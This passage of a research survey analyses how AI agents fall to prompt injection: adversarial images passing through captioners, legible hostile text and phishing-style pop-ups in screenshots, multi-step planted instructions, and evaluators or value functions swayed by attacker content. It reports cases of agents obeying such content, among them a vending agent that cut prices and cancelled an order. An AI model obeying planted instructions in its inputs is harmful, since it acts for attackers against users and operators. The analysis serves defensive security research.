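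The screenshot alone gave an ASR of 10%. If it also succeeded in 10% of the runs in which the self-captioning agent wrote a harmless caption (62% of the total), those runs would contribute 6.2 of the 19 points. The other 12.8 points would come from the 38% of runs with hostile captions, for a pass-through of 34%, the same as for the open-weight captioner. The exact match is probably luck, and 10% may be too high, since a truthful caption should make the altered image less convincing. Even so, a second route could explain much of the gap without any difference in how GPT-4o treats the captions.

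Applying the 34% measured with one captioner to the other would have given a predicted ASR of 13% for the self-captioning agent, well below the actual 19%.

### Image size and accompanying text

Wu and colleagues ran a simplified test to find out why the attack was weakest in screenshots. They placed four pictures, one of them altered, on a blank background and asked the model to pick the picture that matched the attacker's false description. They varied the sizes of the pictures and the screenshot, and ran each version with and without text describing the original pictures.

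| Size of picture and screenshot (pixels) | 128 in 2048 | 256 in 2048 | 128 in 512 | 256 in 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR with no text | 29% | 40% | 45% | 55% |
| ASR with text about the original pictures | 13% | 33% | 22% | 38% |

Truthful text lowered the attack success rate at every size, by 7 to 23 points. Larger pictures raised it by 10 to 20 points. Wu and colleagues attribute the size effect to the share of the screenshot that the picture fills, but the picture's own resolution seems to matter too. With text present, a 256-pixel picture in the large screenshot succeeded more often than a 128-pixel picture in the small one (33% against 22%) although it filled a smaller share of the screenshot, so share alone can't explain the effect.

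They suggest that mobile apps, where images fill more of the screen, may be more vulnerable than ordinary web pages. Newer results from Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, are consistent with this. Their image attack succeeded in 90.0% to 98.2% of cases on retail sites, depending on the model, but in only 69.0% to 80.1% on home-services sites, where thumbnails are often smaller. Requests on those sites also depend more on written details, such as a babysitter's experience, so image size may not be the only cause.

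### Altered images since 2024

Han and colleagues also re-tested the VWA-Adv image attack by a stricter standard, counting a success only if the browser actually clicked on the attacker's listing when the agent would otherwise have chosen a different one. The attack succeeded in 8.9% to 15.6% of cases across four agents. When the listing moved on the page or its neighbours changed, the rate fell to between zero and 5.5%, because the image had been prepared for a single screenshot. These tests used different policy models and a different goal from the original ones, so they don't contradict the 31%, but they suggest it depended on a favourable setting.

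Their own attack prepares the image for many versions of the page and succeeded in 91.9% of cases on average. It assumes the attacker has the agent's code and the policy model's weights, and they tested it on fairly old open-weight models such as LLaVA and Qwen2-VL. Two of the four agents had no separate captioner, and the attack still succeeded against them in 90.0% and 85.4% of cases. The captioner in the 2024 agent was therefore dangerous largely because attackers could obtain its weights, and an open-weight policy model that receives images directly is exposed in the same way.

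Keeping a model's weights secret still offers some protection. An image prepared for one model worked on closely related models in 81.2% to 93.5% of cases, but on models from other families in only 4.5% to 23.8%. The 10% that Wu and colleagues measured for GPT-4o without captions falls within that lower range.

Attacks designed to transfer do considerably better, at least at changing what a model sees. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), slight alterations to unsafe images cut the rate at which GPT-5.5 detected them from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 from 65.7% to 1.0%. More reasoning does not reliably help. In one example, GPT-5.5 resisted an altered image when it answered directly but accepted the false content when it reasoned at length. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all describe an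 altered picture of a panda as a dog, and one of a pizza as elephants.

*Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side, because its invisible image changes did not transfer to proprietary models. However, it used a basic method to try to make models incoherent, while newer attacks try to make them produce a particular false description. The newer results are therefore better evidence of what a capable attacker can do.

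All three papers on transfer test what a model recognises or describes, which corresponds to the edge leaving a captioner. On that edge, current closed models look no safer than GPT-4o did with its 38% of hostile captions. The papers do not measure how often an agent then acts on the false description. The 2024 pass-through figures are a poor guide to this because they varied so much, even for one model.

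### Readable text in a screenshot

An attacker can also put ordinary, legible words into an image, for example on a sign. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which covers robots, treats this as a separate entry point from altered pixels. Altered pixels make the agent perceive the scene wrongly, whereas an agent that sees a hostile sign reads the words correctly but then wrongly treats them as a command. Better vision may help against altered pixels, but not against the sign, because it makes the words easier to read.

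Such text can appear in many places on a web page. *VPI-Bench* (2025) contains 306 cases with visible hostile instructions on five platforms. Attacks succeeded in up to 51% of cases against computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, and in up to 100% against browser-use agents, which work inside a web browser.

More recent attacks don't need to state a hostile instruction. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested pop-ups with routine messages, such as a notice that the user's session has expired. The button led to the attacker's sign-in page, to a page asking for permissions or straight to a file download. Without defences, the attack succeeded in 92.0% of runs against an agent that saw only screenshots and in 89.3% against one that also received a list of the page's buttons and fields.

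The second input probably made so little difference because it contained nothing about the danger. The list gave each element's number, role and label, but not the address behind the button. Plenty of people would click on such a pop-up too, so the test is closer to phishing than to the injected commands in VWA-Adv. Both agents also used the same small open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and a frontier model might click less often. Zhang and colleagues found that attackers who adapt to a defence can usually get past it.

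### Screens compared with other inputs in frontier models

The best figures for the leading closed models come from their developers' own reports, which separate results by the kind of work the agent does. Agents have generally been most vulnerable when operating graphical interfaces. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported test results for Claude Opus 4.6 without extra safeguards. In a coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

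If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would reach a 78.6% success rate after about eight attempts. It took 200, which suggests that some scenarios were easy to break and others almost impossible. The single-attempt average is therefore a poor guide to the risk in any particular scenario.

By September the rates were much lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results on 1,804 attacks that the security company Gray Swan selected from public competitions. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 4.1% of cases when the model operated a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. These tests ran without protections specific to prompt injection. Other developers' models had higher overall rates, with 9.2% for the most resistant of them and between 24% and 53% for most.

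In VWA-Adv, injected text succeeded four times as often as an altered image in a screenshot. Newer results seem to reverse that order, but they compare agents that operate graphical interfaces with coding agents, which have different tasks and available actions. Attacks on graphical interface agents may also consist of readable text, as in the pop-up tests. The newer results therefore show that screens remain a weak point, but not whether hostile words are riskier in an image than the same words as text.

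Attack success rates measured on a fixed set of attacks also change with the set. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. After Gray Swan's benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model. The Decoder also reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. That result applies to Anthropic's own software. If the true rate were 1%, there would still be about a 27% chance of no successes in 129 independent scenarios.

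OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect injections the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI's published figures don't separate images from text, so they can't show whether screenshots are still weaker than other inputs.

### Text in web pages and files

Text injection remains very effective against some open-weight agents. *WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on DeepSeek-V3.1 on long browsing tasks. The attacker in VWA-Adv could add only one piece of text, but WebTrap's attacker placed three along the agent's likely route. Each contained an instruction to take a small step, and the last included instructions to take the harmful action and then return to the user's task. The attack succeeded in 66.67% of the long tasks on a GitLab site.

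The best single piece of text reached 58.33% on the same tasks. Judging by the percentages, each setting probably had 24 tasks, so the difference is two tasks. On short tasks the gap was larger, with 50.00% for the three-part attack and 29.17% for the single text. On the long tasks, the three-part attack had a clearer advantage in concealment. The agent still completed the user's task in 75.00% of runs, against 41.67% with the single text, and a user who gets the expected result has less reason to check what else the agent did.

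The same method worked on an agent that browsed a file directory, where it was the only attack tested that succeeded in leaking data. A real attacker could do this by contributing changes to a public code repository, including to the instruction files that coding agents load when they start work.

Frontier models resist known text attacks far better, but a persistent attacker can still get through. Besides the fixed set, Anthropic reports a coding test in which an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, after practising on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. Without protections specific to prompt injection, 9.26% of its attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded, and it succeeded at least once in 31 scenarios. With those protections, the figures were 2.05% and 18 scenarios. Real attackers seldom get so much practice on their exact target, but the 0.3% for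 coding on the fixed set isn't an upper limit.

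## The model that chooses actions, tested on its own

Hostile content that gets through an agent's inputs reaches the policy model, which chooses whether to act on it. Tests of a whole agent mix this choice with the effects of other components and with chance differences in which pages the agent opened. For instance, GPT-4o's results on VWA-Adv changed with the captioner in front of it. To compare policy models, researchers have to give each one the same hostile text at the same point in the same task.

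### Threat snapshots

Bazinska and colleagues test the model on its own by freezing an agent at the step where the attack arrives. Their threat snapshot consists of the exact context the model would receive at that step, a rule for inserting an attack into it, and a rule for scoring the model's output from 0 to 1 by how well it meets the attacker's goal. The tester inserts an attack, runs the model once on the resulting context, and scores the output without letting the agent take any further steps.

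In one snapshot, a travel assistant called Trippy Planner has already fetched several web pages and blogs and is about to write a seven-day adventure itinerary for Armenia. One of the pages belongs to an attacker, who wants the itinerary to include a link to a fake payment site. The tester inserts the attack text where that page's content appears in the context, calls the model once and measures how much of the phishing link appears in the itinerary.

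Each snapshot comes in three versions. The first has a system prompt with minimal security rules. The second has a more thorough prompt and, where relevant, more harmless material in the context. The third uses the first prompt and adds a defence in which the same model also acts as a judge.

The benchmark, b³, covers ten agents and therefore has 30 snapshots. The other agents include a code reviewer that reads a poisoned file of coding rules, a chatbot with a hostile entry in its memory, and an investment adviser assessing a document from a company called PonziCorp. In four of the ten, the attacker is the user typing into the chat, so a model's overall score reflects its resistance to direct attacks as well as to indirect injection.

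### Collecting attacks from players

Bazinska and colleagues collected attacks through an online game, recruiting 947 players and randomly assigning each to one of seven models. Players saw a score after every attempt and competed on a leaderboard. They produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935, or about 6%, scored high enough to count as successes.

The researchers then ran every successful attack against all seven models and kept the seven best for each snapshot, 210 in total. They tested 34 models, some of them with reasoning both on and off. Each model faced all 21 attacks for an agent in each of that agent's three versions, five times over, which comes to 3,150 scored attempts. The vulnerability score is the average:

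V(m) = average over 30 snapshots, 21 attacks and 5 repetitions of the score s.

A lower score is better. An output that reveals half of a secret prompt earns partial credit, so the score is not quite an attack success rate (ASR).

The 210 selected attacks had a mean score of 0.56, while the weaker, publicly released attacks had a mean of 0.18. A developer who tested a model only with the public set could conclude that the model was about three times as resistant as it is.

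### Reasoning, size and the ranking

Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning came first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning and Haiku 4.5 without it. Turning reasoning on made most models more secure, but two very small ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano, became less secure. Bazinska and colleagues note that the general benefit contradicts what Andy Zou and colleagues concluded from a public competition earlier in 2025. Reasoning did not reliably help against the altered images described in the previous section, so its benefit may depend on the kind of attack.

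Model size made little difference to security. Without reasoning, larger models were no more secure than smaller ones from the same family, and some were less secure. With reasoning on, larger models did modestly better, mostly because the very smallest did badly. General ability correlated only loosely with security, and the two most capable models tested, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked 8th and 14th.

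Newer models were more secure than their predecessors, but the researchers' choice of attacks probably exaggerates the improvement. Players had developed the attacks against seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the researchers kept the attacks that worked best on those seven. Nobody had a chance to adapt an attack to Haiku 4.5. The ranking stayed stable when the researchers varied their selection, but reselecting from the same pool would not remove the newer models' advantage. This problem affects the comparison of reasoning on and off less, because both settings use the same model.

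Closed models also generally did better than open-weight ones. But calls to closed models usually pass through the provider's filters, so the comparison is partly between models with filters and models without them.

The rankings changed with the type of attack. A model that resists commands from a user may not resist hidden instructions that trigger a tool call, so developers should look at the scores for the kind of attack their agent will face. Even these scores cover only some of the ways to mislead a model. Haiku 4.5, the most secure model on b³, was also the one that usually accepted the heaviest forgery in Wang and Mannby's experiment. That forgery contained false evidence rather than commands, and a model that is good at ignoring commands from an untrusted source can still believe false evidence from one.

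### What a single call leaves out

Testing one call in isolation lets testers compare models and locate the failure. If Trippy Planner's model writes the phishing link, that call is at fault, whatever the rest of the agent would have done. In the agent graph, the tester sets the weight entering the policy model to 1 and measures how much comes out. This measurement is close to pass-through, the first sense of "weakest".

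The risk to a user depends both on how often the model obeys hostile content in the frozen state and on how often the agent reaches that state. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that a snapshot can't show how likely an agent is to retrieve a poisoned document. Suppose one model obeys 50% of the hostile pages it opens but opens one in only 4% of its runs, while another obeys 20% but searches more widely and opens one in 20% of its runs. The first model fails in 2% of runs and the second in 4%, although the second would score much better on a snapshot.

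The test also leaves out what happens to the model's output afterward. A filter might remove the phishing link, or a later model call might detect it. But an instruction that fails once often stays in the context and may succeed at the next step. Bazinska and colleagues argue that a model that is weak in a single step will also be weak over many. That is reasonable for the model, but an agent with a weak model and a good filter can still be safe.

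They suggest covering longer attacks by linking snapshots. In their example, a research agent reads the web and writes reports, and a trading agent with permission to buy and sell acts on them. One snapshot tests whether a hostile page can get chosen text into the report, and the other tests whether hostile text in a report can trigger a purchase. They propose taking the smaller of the two scores as a lower bound on the combined risk.

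If the scores are success rates, the smaller one is an upper bound on this route's success rate, as it is for any single chain. Bazinska and colleagues reason that the chain covers only some of the ways an attack could succeed. That is true, but the smaller score can still overstate the total risk when the other ways rarely work. The example also assumes that an attacker who can get one text into the report can get any text into it, but a research agent that paraphrases might prevent that.

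### Adding the scaffold one feature at a time

A snapshot keeps the surroundings fixed and changes the model. In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead kept the same model, GPT-4o, and gradually added a scaffold, meaning the prompts and software that turn a model into an agent. The scaffold came from OpenHands, an open-source agent platform.

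In their tests, the attacker is the user. They gave GPT-4o ten harmful requests, such as writing a phishing email to get someone's personal information, and tried each request three times per configuration. They first put the request in both the system prompt and the user's message. Next they told the model which browser actions it could take and had it choose them one at a time. Finally they added the event stream, the running record of past actions and observed pages. The last two rows show variations on the complete agent.

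| Configuration | Refused outright | Never refused | Made a harmful plan | Completed the harmful task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a chatbot | 100% | 0% | 0% | – |
| + request in system prompt | 93.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% | – |
| + one action at a time | 73.3% | 26.7% | 26.7% | – |
| + event stream (complete agent) | 53.3% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Complete agent, request not paraphrased | 66.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
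| Complete agent on real websites | 10.0% | 66.7% | 30.0% | 3.3% |

Chiang and colleagues open their paper by comparing a "jailbreak rate" of 46.6% for the agent with 0% for the chatbot. The agent's rate counts the runs in which it never refused, which were 14 out of 30 (46.7% when rounded correctly). It completed the harmful task in only 10 of those 14, or 33.3% of all runs. In the other four, it neither refused nor produced a workable harmful plan. The 33.3% figure is the right one to compare with the ASR reported in other studies.

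The features' effects depended on one another. When the request was only in the user's message, GPT-4o refused every time, even when told to act one step at a time. With the request also in the system prompt, that instruction cut outright refusals by 20 percentage points. In the version without an event stream, moving the request out of the system prompt would therefore have eliminated the harmful plans, while removing step-by-step action would have reduced them from 26.7% to 6.7%. These hardening gains overlap, so adding them would count some failures twice.

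Chiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's safety training did not prepare it for user requests in the system prompt, and that a model choosing one small action at a time may lose track of the overall purpose. Having the model plan the whole sequence in advance cut refusals by only 10 points, which fits the second explanation. But each 10-point change is only three runs, and the three tries at a request are not independent. The results are fairly convincing evidence of a difference between the chatbot and the complete agent, but not of how the individual features rank in importance.

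The event stream's effect is also smaller than it first appears. With it, six more runs had no refusal, but only two more produced a harmful plan. OpenHands paraphrases the request before passing it to the model, which similarly reduced refusals without changing the number of harmful tasks completed.

On real websites the agent refused outright in three runs but completed only one harmful task. Chiang and colleagues attribute the low completion rate to the complexity of real pages, which GPT-4o struggled to navigate. The agent therefore failed from lack of ability rather than resistance, and a more capable model that was equally willing would do more harm.

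All of this concerns harmful requests from users, so it applies only indirectly to injected content. In an injection the attacker is not the user, so putting the user's request in the system prompt does not give the attacker more authority, though it could if the agent rewrote its goals using outside text and put the result there. Many injected goals, such as adding an item to a shopping cart, would also look harmless to a model trained to refuse dangerous requests. But with injections too, the same model can behave very differently in a different scaffold, so a snapshot score describes the model and the frozen context together.

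### Injection rates for leading models in 2026

The newest injection rates come mainly from system cards, the safety reports developers publish with new models. OpenAI measures indirect injection with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the GPT-5.6 results, and *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives a later result. Digital Applied (2026) reports a coding test from Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, and VentureBeat reports the effect of safeguards on Claude Opus 4.6. The table also includes the Fable 5.1 results described in the previous section. A dash means the setting is unclear.

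| Model and month | Attacker | Attempts | Safeguards outside the model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface (February) | – | 200 | off / on | 78.6% / 57.1% by the last attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding (reported in June) | adaptive | 200 per scenario | – | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5, coding (June) | adaptive | 200 per scenario | – | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-Red | average per attempt | – | 3.77% |
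| Claude Fable 5.1, graphical interface (September) | fixed set | 15 | off | 4.1% by the last attempt |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding (September) | adaptive, with practice | 200 per scenario | off / on | 9.26% / 2.05% of attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-Red | average per attempt | – | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | – | – | – | 2.87% |

These rates can't be used to rank the models. On coding, Fable 5.1 appears more than twenty times as vulnerable as Fable 5, released three months earlier. A harder test, with an attacker who had practised, is a likelier explanation than a sudden drop in robustness. Even if Fable 5's 0.41% was measured with outside safeguards in place, the comparable figure for Fable 5.1 would be 2.05%, still five times as high.

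Safeguards outside the model help less against a persistent attacker than the average per attempt suggests. For Fable 5.1, they cut the share of successful attempts by 78%, but the number of scenarios the attacker eventually broke fell by only 42%. For Opus 4.6, they reduced the attacker's success after 200 attempts by about a quarter. Anyone choosing a model for a new agent also needs to know whether the safeguards come with it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Anthropic's two newest releases are the same underlying model with different safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. Two products can therefore share a policy model and still respond differently to an attack.

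GPT-6 Astra's 0.21% is the lowest rate in the table, but OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train the model, and a model trained against one attacker may remain weaker against others. To account for this, OpenAI takes half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker that supplied no training data. Even at a rate of 0.21%, an attacker who made about 330 independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

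GPT-6 Sol is in the same family as Astra, but its rate is about fourteen times Astra's. If OpenAI tested both in the same way, a developer who switched from Astra to Sol would lose most of the improvement since GPT-5.6 Sol.

Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeed far less often than indirect ones. TechRepublic reports success rates against GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect attacks. A plausible reason is that a conflict between a user and a developer has a clear answer, whereas an agent is supposed to use the emails and web pages it reads and must work out which parts are information and which are someone else's instructions. Success rates also vary by technique, which averages don't show. The Fake Chain-of-Thought attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against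 GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outside testing reduces the problem of developers choosing their own attacks, though the testers are not fully independent of the developers. Gray Swan supplied the fixed set in the table, and both Anthropic and OpenAI use its tests. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest rate yet seen on one of them. Gray Swan also led the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and the American and British government AI institutes. A shared set of attacks still allows a fair comparison between models if the number of attempts and the safeguards are also the same.

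The probability of a breach in a working product depends on what the agent has permission to do, so none of these percentages measures it. OpenAI's researchers also used GPT-Red to attack Vendy, an agent that ran a vending machine in one of the company's offices. The attacks worked: Vendy cut its prices, put a product that cost over $100 on sale for 50 cents and called off an order that a different customer had placed.

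## Evaluators and value functions

An agent can still be safe if its policy model sometimes follows hostile content, as long as another component catches the mistake. Developers often add a component that checks the policy model's work, usually to improve performance on ordinary tasks. Wu and colleagues tested two such designs on VWA-Adv, their benchmark of attacks on web agents. In both, the checker lowered the attack success rate (ASR) when it read clean input and raised the rate when it read the attacker's content.

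### Two ways to check a policy model

The evaluator in a reflexion agent reads the record of a whole attempt. It either accepts the attempt, which ends the run, or writes a reflection to guide another try. Wu and colleagues allowed two attempts.

The value function in a tree-search agent scores the policy model's proposed actions before the agent takes one. Search can look many steps ahead, but Wu and colleagues used a version that compares three actions and looks only one step deep.

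An evaluator can add new text to the policy model's input, while a value function can only influence which of the policy model's proposed actions is chosen.

### The reflexion agent

These tests used GPT-4o and the open-weight captioner from the image attacks. Wu and colleagues simulated an attack on one component by giving it the hostile captions and giving the other component clean ones. The percentages below are shares of all runs.

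| Components that read hostile captions | Hostile first attempts accepted | Hostile reflections | Hostile second attempts | Final ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy model (no evaluator in the agent) | – | – | – | 31% |
| Policy model only | 18% | 0% | 7% | 25% |
| Policy model and evaluator | 21% | 6% | 15% | 36% |
| Evaluator only | – | 9% | 8% | 8% |

The 15% is the final attack success rate (ASR) minus the accepted first attempts. The last row assumes that a policy model with clean captions does nothing to help the attacker on its first attempt.

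Compared with the agent without an evaluator, the clean evaluator cut the ASR by 19% and the attacked one raised it by 16%. The paper's abstract reports a 15% rise, and its introduction reports a 23% fall and a 20% rise, so the absolute figures are safer to use.

The table can be summarised in a formula:

ASR = h − r + s,

where h is the share of runs with a hostile first attempt, r is the share in which the evaluator rejects that attempt, and s is the share with a hostile second attempt. With a clean evaluator, this is 31 − 13 + 7 = 25. With an attacked one, it is 31 − 10 + 15 = 36. An evaluator therefore improves security only if it rejects more hostile first attempts than the number of hostile second attempts that follow.

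Hostile captions in the evaluator's input raised the ASR by 11 points, from 25% to 36%. Second attempts accounted for 8 of those points, and wrongly accepted first attempts for the other 3. If the agent had stopped after a rejection, its ASR would have been 18% with a clean evaluator and 21% with an attacked one, both well below 31%. However, such an agent would complete fewer ordinary tasks, and an attacker who only wanted the task to fail could achieve that by causing a false rejection.

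The policy model also followed hostile advice from the evaluator far more often than hostile captions from the captioner. When only the evaluator read hostile captions, it wrote hostile advice in 9% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 8%. The pass-through was therefore 89%, compared with 34% for hostile captions from the same captioner. If the test covered all 200 tasks, these figures represent only 18 and 16 runs, but the gap is large. A plausible explanation is that the advice looks like feedback from the agent's own system, whereas a caption full of capitals and exclamation marks looks out of place.

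Even the clean evaluator accepted 18 of the 31 points of hostile first attempts. One reason may be that it checked whether the agent had met the user's goal, and some attacks told the agent to do the user's task plus something extra, such as upvoting a post. Such an attempt can pass that check. The evaluator also read a record produced by a misled policy model, so its input was not entirely clean. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, could mislead models that judged web tasks. Giving the judges more computation reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

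The formula also holds only if rejecting an attempt undoes it. An agent can discard a false answer before the user sees it, but it can't take back an email it has sent. For irreversible actions, the clean evaluator's 25% is too optimistic, because every hostile first attempt would count even if the evaluator rejected it.

### The tree-search agent

The results for the value function followed the same pattern.

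| Components that read hostile captions | Final ASR | Change from 31% |
|---|---|---|
| Policy model (no value function in the agent) | 31% | – |
| Policy model only | 26% | −16% |
| Policy model and value function | 38% | +23% |
| Value function only | 8% | – |

Because a value function can't propose actions, an attack success rate of 38% means the policy model proposed hostile actions in at least 38% of runs. Without search, the agent took hostile actions in only 31%. When asked for three proposals, the policy model included hostile actions that the agent would not otherwise have taken, and the misled value function selected them.

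This also suggests that the clean value function did better than it seems. Wu and colleagues describe it as reducing attack success from the policy model's 31% to 26%. But the policy model read the same hostile captions in both tests, so it probably proposed hostile actions in about 38% of runs here too. If so, the value function prevented about 12 percentage points of attack success, 7 of which the search had made possible.

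When only the value function read hostile captions, the attacker still succeeded in 8% of runs. The policy model received clean captions, but some of the attacker's goals in VWA-Adv are ordinary actions, such as adding an item to the cart, which the model might list as an alternative. It would be much less likely to propose giving the user a false email address for a seller. A misled value function is therefore most dangerous when the attacker wants something the agent might do anyway.

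Sampling more proposals makes this problem worse. If the attacker's preferred action has a 3% chance of appearing in each independent sample, it appears at least once in three samples 9% of the time and in twenty samples 46% of the time. If the scorer always ranks that action highest, the agent will select it whenever it appears.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a related effect in robots. In one example, a robot's model proposed between 5 and 50 candidate movements and an imperfect verifier picked one. As the number of candidates grew, the verifier's score for the chosen movement kept rising, while the score from an accurate simulator fell. The larger set gave the verifier more chances to pick a movement it overrated.

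### How much the 2024 results establish

If each test covered all 200 tasks, the rise from 31% to 36% is ten tasks, and the rise from 31% to 38% is fourteen. These gaps are about 1.1 and 1.5 standard errors if the conditions are treated as separate samples, so chance could easily produce them. The gaps between a clean and an attacked checker are 11 and 12 points, or about 2.4 and 2.6 standard errors. The results are therefore better evidence that a checker's input matters than that an attacked checker is worse than none. Running the same tasks in every condition makes the comparisons more precise than these estimates, but the gain depends on how many tasks changed outcome in each direction.

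The tests also used only one policy model, one captioner, two attempts and a shallow search. The hostile captions were designed to change what an agent did or reported, and an attacker who wrote text specifically for the evaluator might do better. Wu and colleagues expect that stronger attacks could compromise evaluators more easily.

In these tests, the policy model was still the weaker component in all three senses. Its pass-through for hostile captions was 34%, while the evaluator turned only about a tenth of them into hostile advice. In the fully attacked reflexion agent, cleaning the policy model's input would cut the attack success rate by 28 points, and cleaning the evaluator's would cut it by 11. The damage from compromising one input was 25% for the policy model and 8% for the evaluator. Adding a component can therefore make an agent less secure even if the new component is more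 robust than the existing ones.

The base rate of 31% is out of date. In a public competition reported in March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues found success rates between 0.5% and 8.5% across 13 models, even though attackers could see the full conversation. A lower base rate limits how much an evaluator can help, because r in the formula can't exceed h. If only 2% of first attempts are hostile, a perfect evaluator can reduce the ASR by at most 2 points, but hostile advice could still raise it by more. Newer models should also make better evaluators, so an evaluator's net effect on a current agent needs to be measured again.

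### When a checker shares the attacker's input

*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a paper on robots that manipulate objects, gives a condition for a checker to be useful. Suppose a model proposes good actions with probability p, and a checker judges any action correctly with probability q, independently of the model. Among the actions the checker approves, the share that are good is

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)),

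which is greater than p only if q is above 50%. A checker that does no better than a coin toss adds nothing, and a worse one does harm.

This model gives a rough estimate of how much the hostile captions mattered in the tree-search results. With three independent proposals, each hostile 31% of the time, a checker with 58% accuracy would lower the ASR to 26%, and one with about 40% accuracy would raise it to 38%. This simplified model suggests that the value function was only slightly better than chance with clean captions and somewhat worse than chance with hostile ones.

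The independence assumption fails in the real agent, because one hostile caption can both cause a bad proposal and cause the checker to approve it. A checker's average accuracy therefore doesn't show how well it handles attacks. If 1% of runs contain an attack, a checker could be right in 99% of runs and wrong in every attacked one. The 50% threshold therefore has to hold on the attacked runs.

Newer designs often share inputs in this way. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) tests an arrangement much like Wu and colleagues' search. The agent samples three actions at each step, and a verifier reads the same interaction history and chooses among them. In *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), the verifier reads the policy's current observation and its reasoning, and the system averages several verdicts on each action. Averaging reduces random errors, but not an error that hostile text causes in every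 verdict.

Studies of models as judges confirm that hostile text can manipulate an evaluator. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes research in which short phrases added to a text made judges inflate its score regardless of its quality. In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) found that attacks on a small judge, Gemma-3-4B, succeeded 65.9% of the time on average. Attacks also transferred between different models 50.5% to 62.6% of the time, so using another model as the checker offers only partial protection. They recommend using committees of different models and comparing answers with one another instead of scoring each one alone.

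Removing commands from the judge's input would not be enough either. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) uses the term "judgment manipulation" for content that sways a decision without giving any instruction, and gives the example of an agent that reviews a submitted paper. Judges are especially exposed to this because they must evaluate the content the attacker wrote.

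Most of these studies tested judges that grade text, so they don't show how often a whole agent would fail. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) tested a verifier in an agent that operates graphical interfaces. In one setting, the verifier lowered the success rate of an image attack from 43.75% to 36.42%, a relative fall of 17%, which is close to the 16% and 19% that Wu and colleagues measured for clean checkers.

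A checker can get cleaner input by inspecting the result of an action. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) describes an agent that emailed a slide deck to a group, as the user had asked. A judge that read the transcript treated the email as routine and internal, while one that queried the system's records found an outside address in the group. In *OpenComputer* (2026), whose tests had no attacker, programs that inspected an application's state agreed with human judges on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for a model that judged from the action record and screenshots. A fixed program also can't follow an instruction hidden in the data it compares.

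However, restricting what a model-based checker reads can make its verdicts less reliable. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, gave verifiers the same agent runs in full and with some detail hidden. Up to 31% of the verdicts that were correct with the full record became wrong or unusable. Restoring the hidden detail recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. In an attacked run, the hidden detail may include the hostile text.

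### Longer reasoning in a single model

Reflexion and tree search both use more inference-time compute, which is computation done while the agent is running. A model can also do this on its own by reasoning for longer before it acts. This adds no separate checker to the agent graph, since the same model processes the same hostile text for longer.

Early results were encouraging. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that more reasoning generally made OpenAI's models harder to attack. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind VWA-Adv) extended the finding to open-weight models. Raising the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored from about 35% to 75%. The prompts explicitly told the model to ignore such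 instructions, and longer reasoning gave it more opportunity to apply that rule. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) predicted that self-reflection would become a more useful defence as reasoning improved.

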